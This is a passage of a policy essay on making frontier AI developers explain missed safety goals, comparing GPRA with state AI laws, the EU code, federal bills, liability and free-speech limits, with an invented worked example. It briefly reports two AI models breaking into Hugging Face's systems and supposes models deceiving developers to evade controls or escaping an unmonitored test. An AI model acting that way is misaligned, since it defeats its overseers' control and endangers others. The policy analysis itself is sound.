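The larger difference is that an agency publishes its explanations, while the code does not expressly require a developer to give even the AI Office its yearly assessment. The code does require the developer to give the office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can ask for evidence that a company has followed the code, and could presumably obtain the assessment that way. The company also decides what counts as non-adherence, so a developer that read an ambiguous rule in its own favor, as OpenAI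 did over GPT-5.3-Codex, could leave the episode out of its assessment.

Illinois gives that decision to an auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, explain it and its rationale, and recommend any improvements it has. The law requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so a serious departure should appear in the audit report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report.

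The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

The Illinois duty is weaker than GPRA in two ways. It covers only material deviations, and an auditor and a developer may disagree about which ones are material. The developer also does not have to answer the auditor's recommendations or say when it will carry them out. A reader of two successive audits could learn that a problem had persisted, but might not learn whether the developer intended to fix it.

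New York could add a duty to explain without passing another law. The office that implements the RAISE Act may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and the act gives information after a critical safety incident as one example. A rule requiring developers to list each departure from their frameworks, with a reason and a date for fixing it, would seem to fit that power, though a company might challenge it.

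### Explaining an incident

Companies might also explain failures in incident reports, but the state laws mostly require very little in them. California's reporting form covers the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not require developers to give a cause or a remedy. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours in all three if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

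Few events count as reportable incidents. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models injured nobody, so it might not have been reportable under these definitions unless the models' methods counted as such deception.

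Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers what the model produced, what inputs led to it and which safeguards failed.

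An agency could satisfy GPRA with a much less detailed explanation than this. But a report on missed goals can reveal a weakness before it leads to the harm or security breach that would trigger an incident report. For example, a company that promised to monitor all tests in which models use tools, but monitored only half of them, would have to explain the gap even if no incident had occurred.

### Justifying a change

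The AI rules are stricter than GPRA about changes. Under GPRA, an agency can loosen a yearly target in its next plan without giving a reason. In all three states, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The EU code requires every update to have a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed.

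These duties address the problem Zhu measured, that companies' own accounts often leave out material changes to their frameworks. Their effect will depend on how regulators read "material", which the state laws do not define in this context. A company might publish one paragraph to justify a new version with 50 changes. The phrase "that modification" suggests that each material change needs its own reason, but a developer could argue that the whole new version is the modification.

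The 30-day deadline also appears to let a company release a model under a relaxed rule before publishing the change. For example, a company could relax a rule on March 1, release a model under the relaxed rule on March 5 and publish the change on March 30. A prosecutor could argue, though, that the company had to comply with the framework that was public on March 5. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect, with an exception for urgent security fixes, would settle the question.

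### Penalties and enforcement

In California, only the attorney general can sue a large developer, for up to $1 million per violation. The grounds are failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement. New York and Illinois have similar grounds and allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Illinois also penalizes developers for not having an audit. The severity of the violation determines the amount.

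A company that breaks its framework and then claims to have followed it could face two penalties, one for the violation and one for the false statement. The laws exempt a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but they have no such exemption for the violation. A developer that sincerely misread an ambiguous rule in its own framework might therefore escape the penalty for the false statement but still owe the one for the violation, if a court disagreed with its reading.

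How the states will count violations is uncertain. OpenAI, for example, disputes that it broke its framework by omitting risk tiers from three system cards. If a court found that it had, California could seek up to $3 million by counting one violation per card, or up to $12 million by counting one for each of the 12 missing tiers.

Either sum is small for the companies concerned. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% would be $300 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the act, but departing from the voluntary code is not in itself a breach.

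The lawsuit may matter more than the size of the fine. A state that sues can demand internal records, and a public finding that a company misled people about safety could drive away customers. The evidence from hospitals and ambulance services suggests that organisations react to threats to their reputation. Still, a $1 million fine would give a company little reason to delay a valuable model by a month.

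These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. California's has applied only since January 2026, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The EU's duties have covered new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not use its powers, such as requesting information or recalling a model, until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. More public information should follow from January 1, 2027, when California must start producing yearly reports with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed and of warnings from developers' employees.

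If an attorney general did nothing, these laws would be in much the same position as GPRA's old steps for repeated misses, which depended on OMB. But an attorney general has less reason to hold back, because the failures are those of a private company, not of the government the official serves. An outsider who notices a breach can't take over the case, though. The New York and Illinois acts both state that they give private parties no right to sue, and GPRA has the same rule.

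### Who is covered

GPRA covers agencies by default, though OMB can exempt those that spend $20 million a year or less. The state AI laws cover only developers above a computing threshold, and most of the duties, including the framework, apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in revenue.

Spending and revenue also measure different things. An agency that spends a lot has a lot to account for, but an AI company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model without selling anything. California's law would class that company as a "frontier developer" but not a large one. It would have to publish some basic facts when it released a model, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a framework. The civil penalty sections of all three state laws name only large developers, so it is unclear what would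 happen if a smaller one ignored those duties.

The computing test has a different weakness in that it can miss advanced models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The state laws don't count models below that threshold as frontier models.

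The laws would still apply to Anthropic in part. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one. It would then need a framework, and a report on each release, but only for models above the threshold. The catastrophic risk assessments that it publishes in system cards for its other models would be voluntary, however capable those models were.

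The compute threshold will probably cover fewer models at any given level of ability over time. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year could be matched next year with about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The number of models above the threshold could still grow, because developers may also train larger ones. The threshold would then cover the largest models but miss those that match last year's largest with less compute.

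A developer could also have a covered model that it never releases. Suppose it trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it only internally, and has it write training material for a smaller model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The definition counts computing used for the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention computing used to produce training material. If the developer released only the smaller model, it would not have to publish a report on either. It would still have to cover the larger one in its framework and send the state its summaries on internal use.

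The EU's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover the smaller model in this example. But in a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because the act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

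A good argument for counting operations is that a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, but learns what the model can do only by testing it. However, outsiders can't easily check the figure, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

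The most direct fix would be to cover any model that a large developer itself places at or above one of its capability thresholds, regardless of how much computing was used. This would include dangerous models built with little computing. It would also give companies another reason to set thresholds high or test weakly, so it would work best alongside the computing test, with someone outside the company checking the results.

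### The federal proposals

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The law firm's summary mentions no dated targets and no requirement to explain each missed target.

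The draft's main addition is a system of licensed auditors, who would check twice a year whether each large developer had complied with the law and whether its framework was adequate. They would report to a federal AI centre in the Department of Commerce. Illinois only requires auditors to judge compliance, so a company that perfectly followed a weak framework could pass an audit there but fail the federal one. The federal auditors would have to refer any matter involving imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties, but the transparency and audit sections would expire after three years.

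On July 23, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill developed as part of the same project, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Its main parts are transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) shows that the bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would miss the same efficient models as the state laws. But in deciding which companies have heavier duties, it considers spending on AI development as well as revenue, which would make it harder for a rich company with few sales to avoid those duties.

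The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company used only internally. None of the three state laws includes this power. The power suits failures too serious to be dealt with by a fine afterwards, but it would not address a company's repeated failure to meet its safety research goals.

A third proposal came from a developer, Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company had been circulating a confidential draft in Congress and that Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already in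 Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Both congressional proposals would displace state rules too. The Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper thinks this could affect all three state laws on frontier developers. If Congress passed such a law in 2027, it could stop Illinois's audits before the first one took place, along with the only state requirement to explain departures publicly. A federal law could keep that requirement by applying it to its own auditors.

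None of these proposals was close to passing by the autumn. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Eleven other or related AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on September 17 that none had reached the House floor.

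Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. That probably improves the chances of a strong federal law, but not necessarily of the Great American AI Act, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release. President Trump would also have to sign a bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. New sponsors or negotiations would at least give Congress an opportunity to add a requirement to explain each missed goal publicly and set a date for putting it right, as federal agencies have had to do under a 1993 law.

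## Why rules written for agencies fit companies imperfectly

Congress could copy GPRA's duty to explain missed goals into an AI bill in a few lines. But it wrote that duty for agencies, which it creates, funds and can abolish. AI companies get most of their money elsewhere, may be sued over what they admit, and have a constitutional right not to be made to say certain things. Some of these differences are reasons to loosen GPRA's rules for companies, and others are reasons to tighten them.

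### Money and powers

GPRA has no penalty for missing a goal, but Congress has other ways to pressure an agency. The 1993 act preserves Congress's ability to "establish, amend, suspend, or annul a performance goal". If the agency in the veterans example had set an easy target of 40,000, Congress could have replaced it with 30,000. Section 1115 also requires each agency to name its low-priority activities every year and justify the choice with evidence, which gives Congress a list of activities it could cut.

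Nobody has that much control over an AI developer's safety goals. Investors can withhold money, but they mostly want a return, and some may approve if a company misses a safety goal because it moved engineers to a new product. Customers can leave, but many care more about price and what a model can do than about safety research. Courts act only when someone sues. A duty only to explain missed goals would therefore put less pressure on a company than on an agency, which weakens the case for copying GPRA without adding a penalty.

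A government could recreate some of the pressure by making a yearly report on safety goals a condition of its contracts for AI services. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests something like a bond for voluntary reporting. Developers would pay a sum up front and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. For example, a company might deposit $50 million and recover $10 million for each complete report it publishes on time. The refund would depend on reporting, not on reaching the goals, so the company would not gain by choosing easy goals.

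Congress has already adapted GPRA once for an organisation that resembles a business. The Postal Service gets most of its money from customers, and the 1993 act gave it a separate chapter with slightly looser rules. For example, it can describe a goal in the alternative form without OMB's permission. But its duty to explain a missed goal is almost word for word the same as an agency's, including the plans and schedules. Since 2006, a separate regulator has also had to evaluate each year whether the Postal Service met its goals. This is some evidence that the duty can work for an organisation that earns its own revenue, provided that someone else checks the results. However, the Postal Service is still a public body and has no shareholders who might sue.

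### Admitting failure when others can sue

Section 10 of the 1993 act bars anyone outside the federal government from suing to enforce it. An agency can therefore report that it opened three rent-support offices late without giving a homeless veteran grounds to sue it under the act.

The clause refers to provisions and amendments made by the 1993 act, but the U.S. Code shows that a later law replaced the section on performance reports in January 2011, so the clause may not cover the current section. That probably changes little in practice, because federal courts rarely let private parties enforce a statute unless Congress has given them that right. The clause also blocks only suits to enforce the act. It would not stop a lawyer from citing the report in a veteran's other claim against the agency.

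For an AI company, those other claims are the main worry. Suppose a developer misses its goal of monitoring every test in which its models use tools, and reports that it assigned the engineers to a product launch instead. Six months later, a model breaks out of an unmonitored test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers would quote the report to show that the company knew about the gap and had put a product first, and the more honest the explanation, the easier their case would be.

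Kolt and colleagues list legal liability among the main obstacles to reporting, and add that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in limiting its own liability. But an example with invented figures shows how liability could encourage easier targets. Suppose each admitted miss costs a company an average of $10 million in legal fees and settlements. A target with a 60% chance of being met then carries an expected cost of $4 million (0.4 × 10), a target with a 95% chance carries $0.5 million, and a goal too vague for anyone to prove a miss carries none. The company will choose the 95% target over the 60% one unless the more ambitious target is worth at least $3.5 million more to it.

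Under state laws in California, New York and Illinois, a developer that explains how it departed from its own framework may also be admitting to an offence.

Companies sometimes disclose failures despite the fear of lawsuits. Anthropic volunteered in 2024 that it had completed evaluations late, and OpenAI admitted to gaps in its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. But Anthropic's shortfalls had done little harm, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about a break-in at another company. Neither case shows how willing a company would be to explain a serious failure that outsiders had not noticed.

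Liability also puts some of the pressure on companies that Congress's control of the budget puts on agencies. If companies could admit to anything without consequence, a duty to explain missed targets would put even less pressure on them. It is therefore hard to protect companies' explanations without also excusing the failures they explain.

### What a safe harbour can protect

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. US securities law has had one for forward-looking statements since 1995. Kolt and colleagues mention financial regulation as a model for AI reporting.

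The U.S. Code defines forward-looking statements to include "the plans and objectives of management for future operations". A listed company's goal of having a monitoring system ready by January 2027 seems to qualify. If the company misses the goal and investors sue, it can defend itself by showing that it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. If it can't show this, the investors still have to prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement knowing that it was false.

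The warnings have to identify important factors that could change the result, so "circumstances may change" would be a poor warning. "We may move security engineers to urgent incidents" would be better, and readers would also learn something about the company's priorities.

This safe harbour covers only the statements about the future that GPRA requires, which are the goals and the plans for reaching missed goals late. It doesn't cover results or the reasons for a miss, because those are statements about the past, yet they are what a company would most fear seeing quoted in court.

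The safe harbour also excludes many of the relevant companies and lawsuits. It covers only companies already subject to regular reporting under securities law, which leaves out many privately held developers. It does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so if the share prospectus that Anthropic published in November 2026 is for its first public offering, the forecasts in it would not be protected. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits under the securities laws, so it would not protect a developer sued by a hospital that its model had harmed, or by California's attorney general.

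It may also protect too much. The two defences are alternatives, so on a literal reading, a company that gives good enough warnings is protected even if its executives knew the statement was false. Applied to AI safety, the same rule could protect a developer that announced a research goal it never meant to pursue.

Congress wanted the safe harbour to encourage companies to disclose more about their expectations. But according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, observed that companies did not use it to disclose more or better information. One explanation was that courts had given little guidance on how they would apply the protection. AI developers might be just as cautious about a new safe harbour until courts had tested it.

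A better model for explanations may be a rule that US federal courts already apply to repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because shops would otherwise be afraid to make repairs. A legislature could similarly stop lawyers from quoting a developer's explanation of a missed goal as proof of fault, while still letting them demand the underlying records and question the engineers.

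The protection should depend on the report being complete, honest and on time. Kolt and colleagues similarly pair their safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Even with these conditions, an injured person would lose useful evidence, and companies would lobby for the widest protection they could get. A narrow version is probably still justified for research goals and reporting dates, but it is harder to justify for the main safeguards against severe harm, where victims may need every document they can find.

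### What the First Amendment allows

Unlike a federal agency, a company can object that Congress is violating its freedom of speech by making it explain a failure. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make private parties speak as well as its power to silence them.

The result usually depends on how strictly a court examines the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require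 "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

In *Zauderer*, Ohio wanted lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose a plain fact about those services, that losing clients might still owe court costs. Courts have been less willing to accept disclosures that include a judgment. After a 2010 law required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo, the SEC told some of them to report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015, partly because the phrase made companies suggest that they bore moral responsibility for the war. Companies still had to investigate and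 report on where their minerals came from.

The reports at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) are closer to AI safety reports. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories the state chose, including hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked this part of the law under strict scrutiny, but suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies. It also blocked a law requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children, because businesses would have had to give opinions on what was harmful.

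A duty modelled on GPRA would avoid some of these problems. The company would set its own goals in its own words, and the state would only require it to report whether it had met those goals. That is more like disclosing an existing policy than taking a position on hate speech. A law that required every developer to discuss a list of dangers and rate how serious each one was would be easier to challenge.

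The most detailed guidance so far comes from the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling on two California climate laws that business groups had challenged. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court refused to block a requirement that large companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requirements to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, and to assess companies' financial risks from climate change, were likely unconstitutional.

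The court accepted the first requirement because it concerned facts about a company's own activities that mattered to investors. The risk assessments, by contrast, required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, and judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. These rulings suggest the following rough guide for AI developers.

| Part of a report | Closest ruling | Likely position |
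|---|---|---|
| Whether the company met its own target | Reports of a company's own emissions, allowed for now | Fairly safe |
| What its current safety framework contains | Existing moderation policies, which the court suggested a state could require | Fairly safe |
| Why it missed a target | No close match | Safer if limited to facts, such as staffing and dates |
| When it expects to reach the target | Climate-risk reports, but only in part | Uncertain, though a company's own schedule is partly a fact |
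| How likely other people are to misuse its model | Third-party emissions and climate-risk reports, likely unconstitutional | Most at risk |

A state would also need evidence. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies in which companies required to report their emissions cut them by roughly 7% to 8%. California had no such evidence for third-party emissions. Nobody has shown that making AI developers explain missed goals makes their models safer, so a state might do better to argue that buyers and investors need the information.

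California also argued that some companies misled the public about their climate record, but the court found too little evidence that they did so routinely. Legislators writing an AI law could cite Zhu's finding that companies' own accounts left out most material changes to their safety frameworks. That might not be enough, since leaving something out of an announcement does not necessarily mislead anyone.

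All of this is provisional because the judges were divided, they ruled only on which claims were likely to succeed, and further appeals are possible. The lower court must still decide whether the rest of the emissions law can stand without the part on third parties. If it cannot, California could lose the requirement that the judges accepted. Legislators can reduce this risk by writing each reporting duty so that it works without the others.

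A direct challenge to an AI disclosure law is already before the same court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law around the time it took effect in January 2026, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend it. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* standard, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case.

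In July, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief to the Ninth Circuit in favor of transparency. It argued that large AI companies control the information about how their systems are built, which leaves users unable to make informed decisions. xAI asked the court to overturn the judge's decision on November 18, and the court had not published a ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

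A decision for xAI would weaken the legal case for a duty to explain missed targets, because a summary of training data is about as factual as an AI disclosure can be. A decision for California would give that duty only limited support, because explaining a failure involves more judgment than summarizing data. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie each disclosure to a product. Overall, the First Amendment weakens the case for copying GPRA's full duty to explain, but it is much less of an obstacle to requiring companies to list their goals and results.

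To avoid this problem, the law could require companies to send their explanations to a regulator instead of publishing them. Courts may be more lenient about this, since the strict standard in the Ninth Circuit applies mainly to public disclosure. But companies would then avoid most of the public pressure that gives the duty much of its value.

### Keeping part of a report secret

GPRA lets agencies withhold results from the public only if the information is properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. They can't withhold a result just because it is embarrassing. They must still report classified results in an appendix, where officials and legislators with the right clearance can compare them with the goals.

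AI companies have a wider range of secrets than agencies do. California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer makes these decisions itself and does not have to send the unredacted version to anyone unless another rule requires it.

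The Postal Service resembles a company more than an ordinary agency does. The 1993 act lets it put parts of its plan in a non-public annex if another law exempts them from disclosure. That law covers trade secrets and other commercial information. Congress evidently accepted that an organisation with competitors needs more privacy than a government department.

There may also be a constitutional reason to allow some redaction. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains xAI's argument, in its case against the law, that being forced to reveal trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. But a report on missed safety goals would seldom need to include a valuable secret. For example, a company could report that it finished a monitoring system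 four months late without revealing much to competitors.

Security is a better reason for withholding information. A company that reports it has not yet isolated its model weights at one data centre tells thieves where to look. Kolt and colleagues propose giving sensitive details only to the government, and in some cases only to certain parts of it. The company could still tell the public, for example, that it missed two of its seven confidential security goals, that a regulator has the full explanation, and that it will publish the details once it has fixed the problems.

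The appendix is one part of GPRA that AI laws could copy almost unchanged. An appendix that a regulator can read is better than a redaction that nobody outside the company can check, and it adds little burden for a company that has to keep the full text anyway. The regulator would have to protect these appendices well, since together they would describe unfixed weaknesses at every large developer and attract spies.

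### Who writes the report and who signs it

Only federal employees may draft performance reports under GPRA, because the law defines the work as an inherently governmental function. This keeps an agency from hiring a consultant to explain its failures. The same rule would achieve little at a company, because its own public relations staff have as much reason to flatter it as any consultant, and a ban on outside lawyers would be hard to enforce. A company could also have one of its own AI models write the draft, a possibility that rules about employees and contractors were not designed to address.

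Having an officer certify the report would be more useful. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and an officer who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison for up to ten years. An AI developer's chief executive or safety officer could similarly certify that its report lists every goal for the year in its original wording, identifies every missed goal and gives figures that match the company's records. That officer would then be responsible for the report even if another person or an AI system had drafted it.

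The signature should cover only facts of this kind. An officer who had to certify that a model was safe, or that the company had found the true cause of a miss, would refuse to sign or fill the report with qualifications. A narrow certificate would also suit a safe harbour that depends on what an executive knew, because it would record which executive approved the report.

Signed assurances achieved little in the federal government, where agencies reported no material inadequacies in their data even when their inspectors general had concerns. Agency heads faced no personal penalty for being wrong. Penalizing company officers for signing inaccurate reports would probably make the reports more accurate, but it would also give officers another reason to prefer a few vague goals. Requiring a measurable goal for each subject on a minimum list would limit that vagueness.

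### "Comply or explain" in Britain

British listed companies have had a similar duty since the early 1990s. A code of good practice sets out how their boards should work. For example, the same person should not be both chair and chief executive. A company may depart from the code's detailed provisions, but it must explain why to its shareholders.

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied how this worked from 1998 to 2004 at 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Compliance with the code increased, but companies that departed from it often gave shareholders standard explanations that contained very little information.

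These results resemble the low scores Mercatus gave federal agencies for their explanations. They are discouraging for AI because shareholders are in a better position than most readers of a safety report. Shareholders have money at stake, can vote against directors, and can easily see whether one person holds two jobs. If companies can still give them stock phrases, a right to an explanation is unlikely by itself to get the public better answers about a missed safety goal.

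The rise in compliance is harder to interpret, because companies may have improved their boards or may have found it easier to follow the code than to defend a departure, even when the departure suited them. In related work on British companies, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for good reasons performed better than those that fully complied. This may be because successful companies find it easier to justify unusual arrangements, but the result is still a reason not to treat every departure as a failure.

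In 2021, nearly three decades after the rule began, the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, was still publishing advice on how to write better explanations. By then the code itself included instructions for companies to give the background, a clear rationale and the effect of the departure, and to state when they expected to comply if the departure was temporary. That is a little more than GPRA requires. An AI law could use the same wording, but the British experience suggests that someone would also have to read the explanations and send back the poor ones.

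Britain's rule suits companies better than GPRA in one important way, because companies don't write the code and so can't avoid an explanation by loosening it. An AI developer that has to explain only its own missed goals can set easier ones next year, and it has no equivalent of Congress to replace them. A law could also require developers to explain departures from a short common list of standards, such as how soon they publish test results and how much of their models' internal use they monitor. The EU's code of practice already gives developers a common standard that they can't rewrite alone, but it doesn't make them publish their reasons for departing from it.

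## One reporting year for an AI developer, worked through

Northmere is an invented AI developer, and its figures are invented. In this example, Congress has passed a law that applies GPRA's main duties to AI developers. By December 1 each year, Northmere must publish a plan with goals for the next calendar year. Within 150 days of the end of that year, it must publish its results and explain each goal it missed. A federal AI office supervises the system, much as OMB does for agencies.

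Northmere sets three goals for 2028 and misses all of them. Its report is due by May 30, 2029.

| | Risk reports | Blocking harmful requests | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A report by the release date of every new model | At least 95% of 500 requests in an outside test | Two levels of success, described in words |
| Official responsible | Head of policy | Head of safeguards | Head of security |
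| Source of the data | Public release and publication dates | The outside tester's records | A report by hired attackers |
| Main limitation | Dates say nothing about quality | Real attackers may try harder than the testers | One team, working for six weeks |
| Result | 4 of 5 | 455 of 500 (91%) | Above the minimum, below success |

### Three goals and their results

Northmere promises to publish a risk report on every new model by its release date. It plans five releases, so the target is five out of five. Developers already do something like this. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each model, although its broader Risk Reports follow their own schedule.

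The plan has to define "release", because otherwise Northmere could call an early version a trial and publish the report weeks later. It counts any model that people outside the company can use, including previews, as a release. Google DeepMind is less strict about its own assessments and may skip its main capability assessment for low-risk outside uses, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

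Northmere publishes four reports on time, but the report on its fourth model, released on July 11, 2028, doesn't come out until July 29. The data disclosure is short, since anyone can check both dates. Northmere explains that outside biologists had not finished their tests, and that it went ahead because a rival had just launched a similar model. From 2029, its staff will not be able to open a model to customers until the report is online. This addresses the cause, though it also gives staff a reason to publish an unfinished report.

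The goal of blocking 95% of harmful requests is close to a real developer's goal. In its December 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry (xAI, 2025). xAI used an internal test it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Northmere instead hires an outside firm, which writes 500 new requests. In 400 of them a user chats with the model, and in the other 100 the model works with tools such as a web browser.

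Northmere needs to block 475 requests and blocks 455, or 91%. A different set of 500 requests would have given a slightly different score, so it also reports a 95% confidence interval. It uses the Wilson formula, where p is the share blocked, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.91 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 88.2% to 93.2%. The 95% target is above this range, so bad luck in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the miss.

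The mix of requests affects the score more than luck does. Northmere blocks 388 of the 400 chat requests (97%) but only 67 of the 100 requests that involve tools. If the firm had written 470 chat requests and 30 with tools, the same safeguards would have blocked about 476 (0.97 × 470 + 0.67 × 30) and met the target. Northmere therefore has to set the mix in its plan before the year begins.

At least one real model shows a similar gap. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 2% or less for harmful requests in chat, even when users tried to get around the safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests AI agents on harmful tasks, the rate was 30%. xAI had not promised to stay below 5% on AgentHarm, so this was not a missed target. But a company that promised to block 95% of "harmful requests" without naming a test could use the chat figures to report success.

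Northmere can't sensibly set a numerical target for protecting its model weights. If it knows of no thefts in 2028, its defences may be good, nobody may have tried, or a theft may have gone unnoticed. It could count completed security improvements, as Anthropic does in its Roadmap, but the count would not show whether they would stop a thief. The AI office therefore lets it use GPRA's alternative form and describe success in words.

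Northmere starts from Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that do not work for a state to the second level of RAND's scale. Google DeepMind gives examples, such as background checks and incident staff on call around the clock, but expects the concrete measures to change considerably. Northmere's plan describes what attackers must fail to do, so it can change its defences without rewriting the goal:

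- **Minimally effective:** In six weeks, a team of hired attackers with an ordinary employee's account cannot copy any model weights.
- **Successful:** The attackers also fail with the account of an engineer who runs the systems that hold the weights, and Northmere's staff detect every attempt within 24 hours.

The attackers never reach the weights with either account. Staff detect three of the four attempts within a day but take nine days to notice the other. Northmere has exceeded the minimum but missed its goal, so it must explain why. A company grading itself afterwards might well have called this result broadly successful.

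### Two explanations of the same miss

Northmere could explain its 91% like this:

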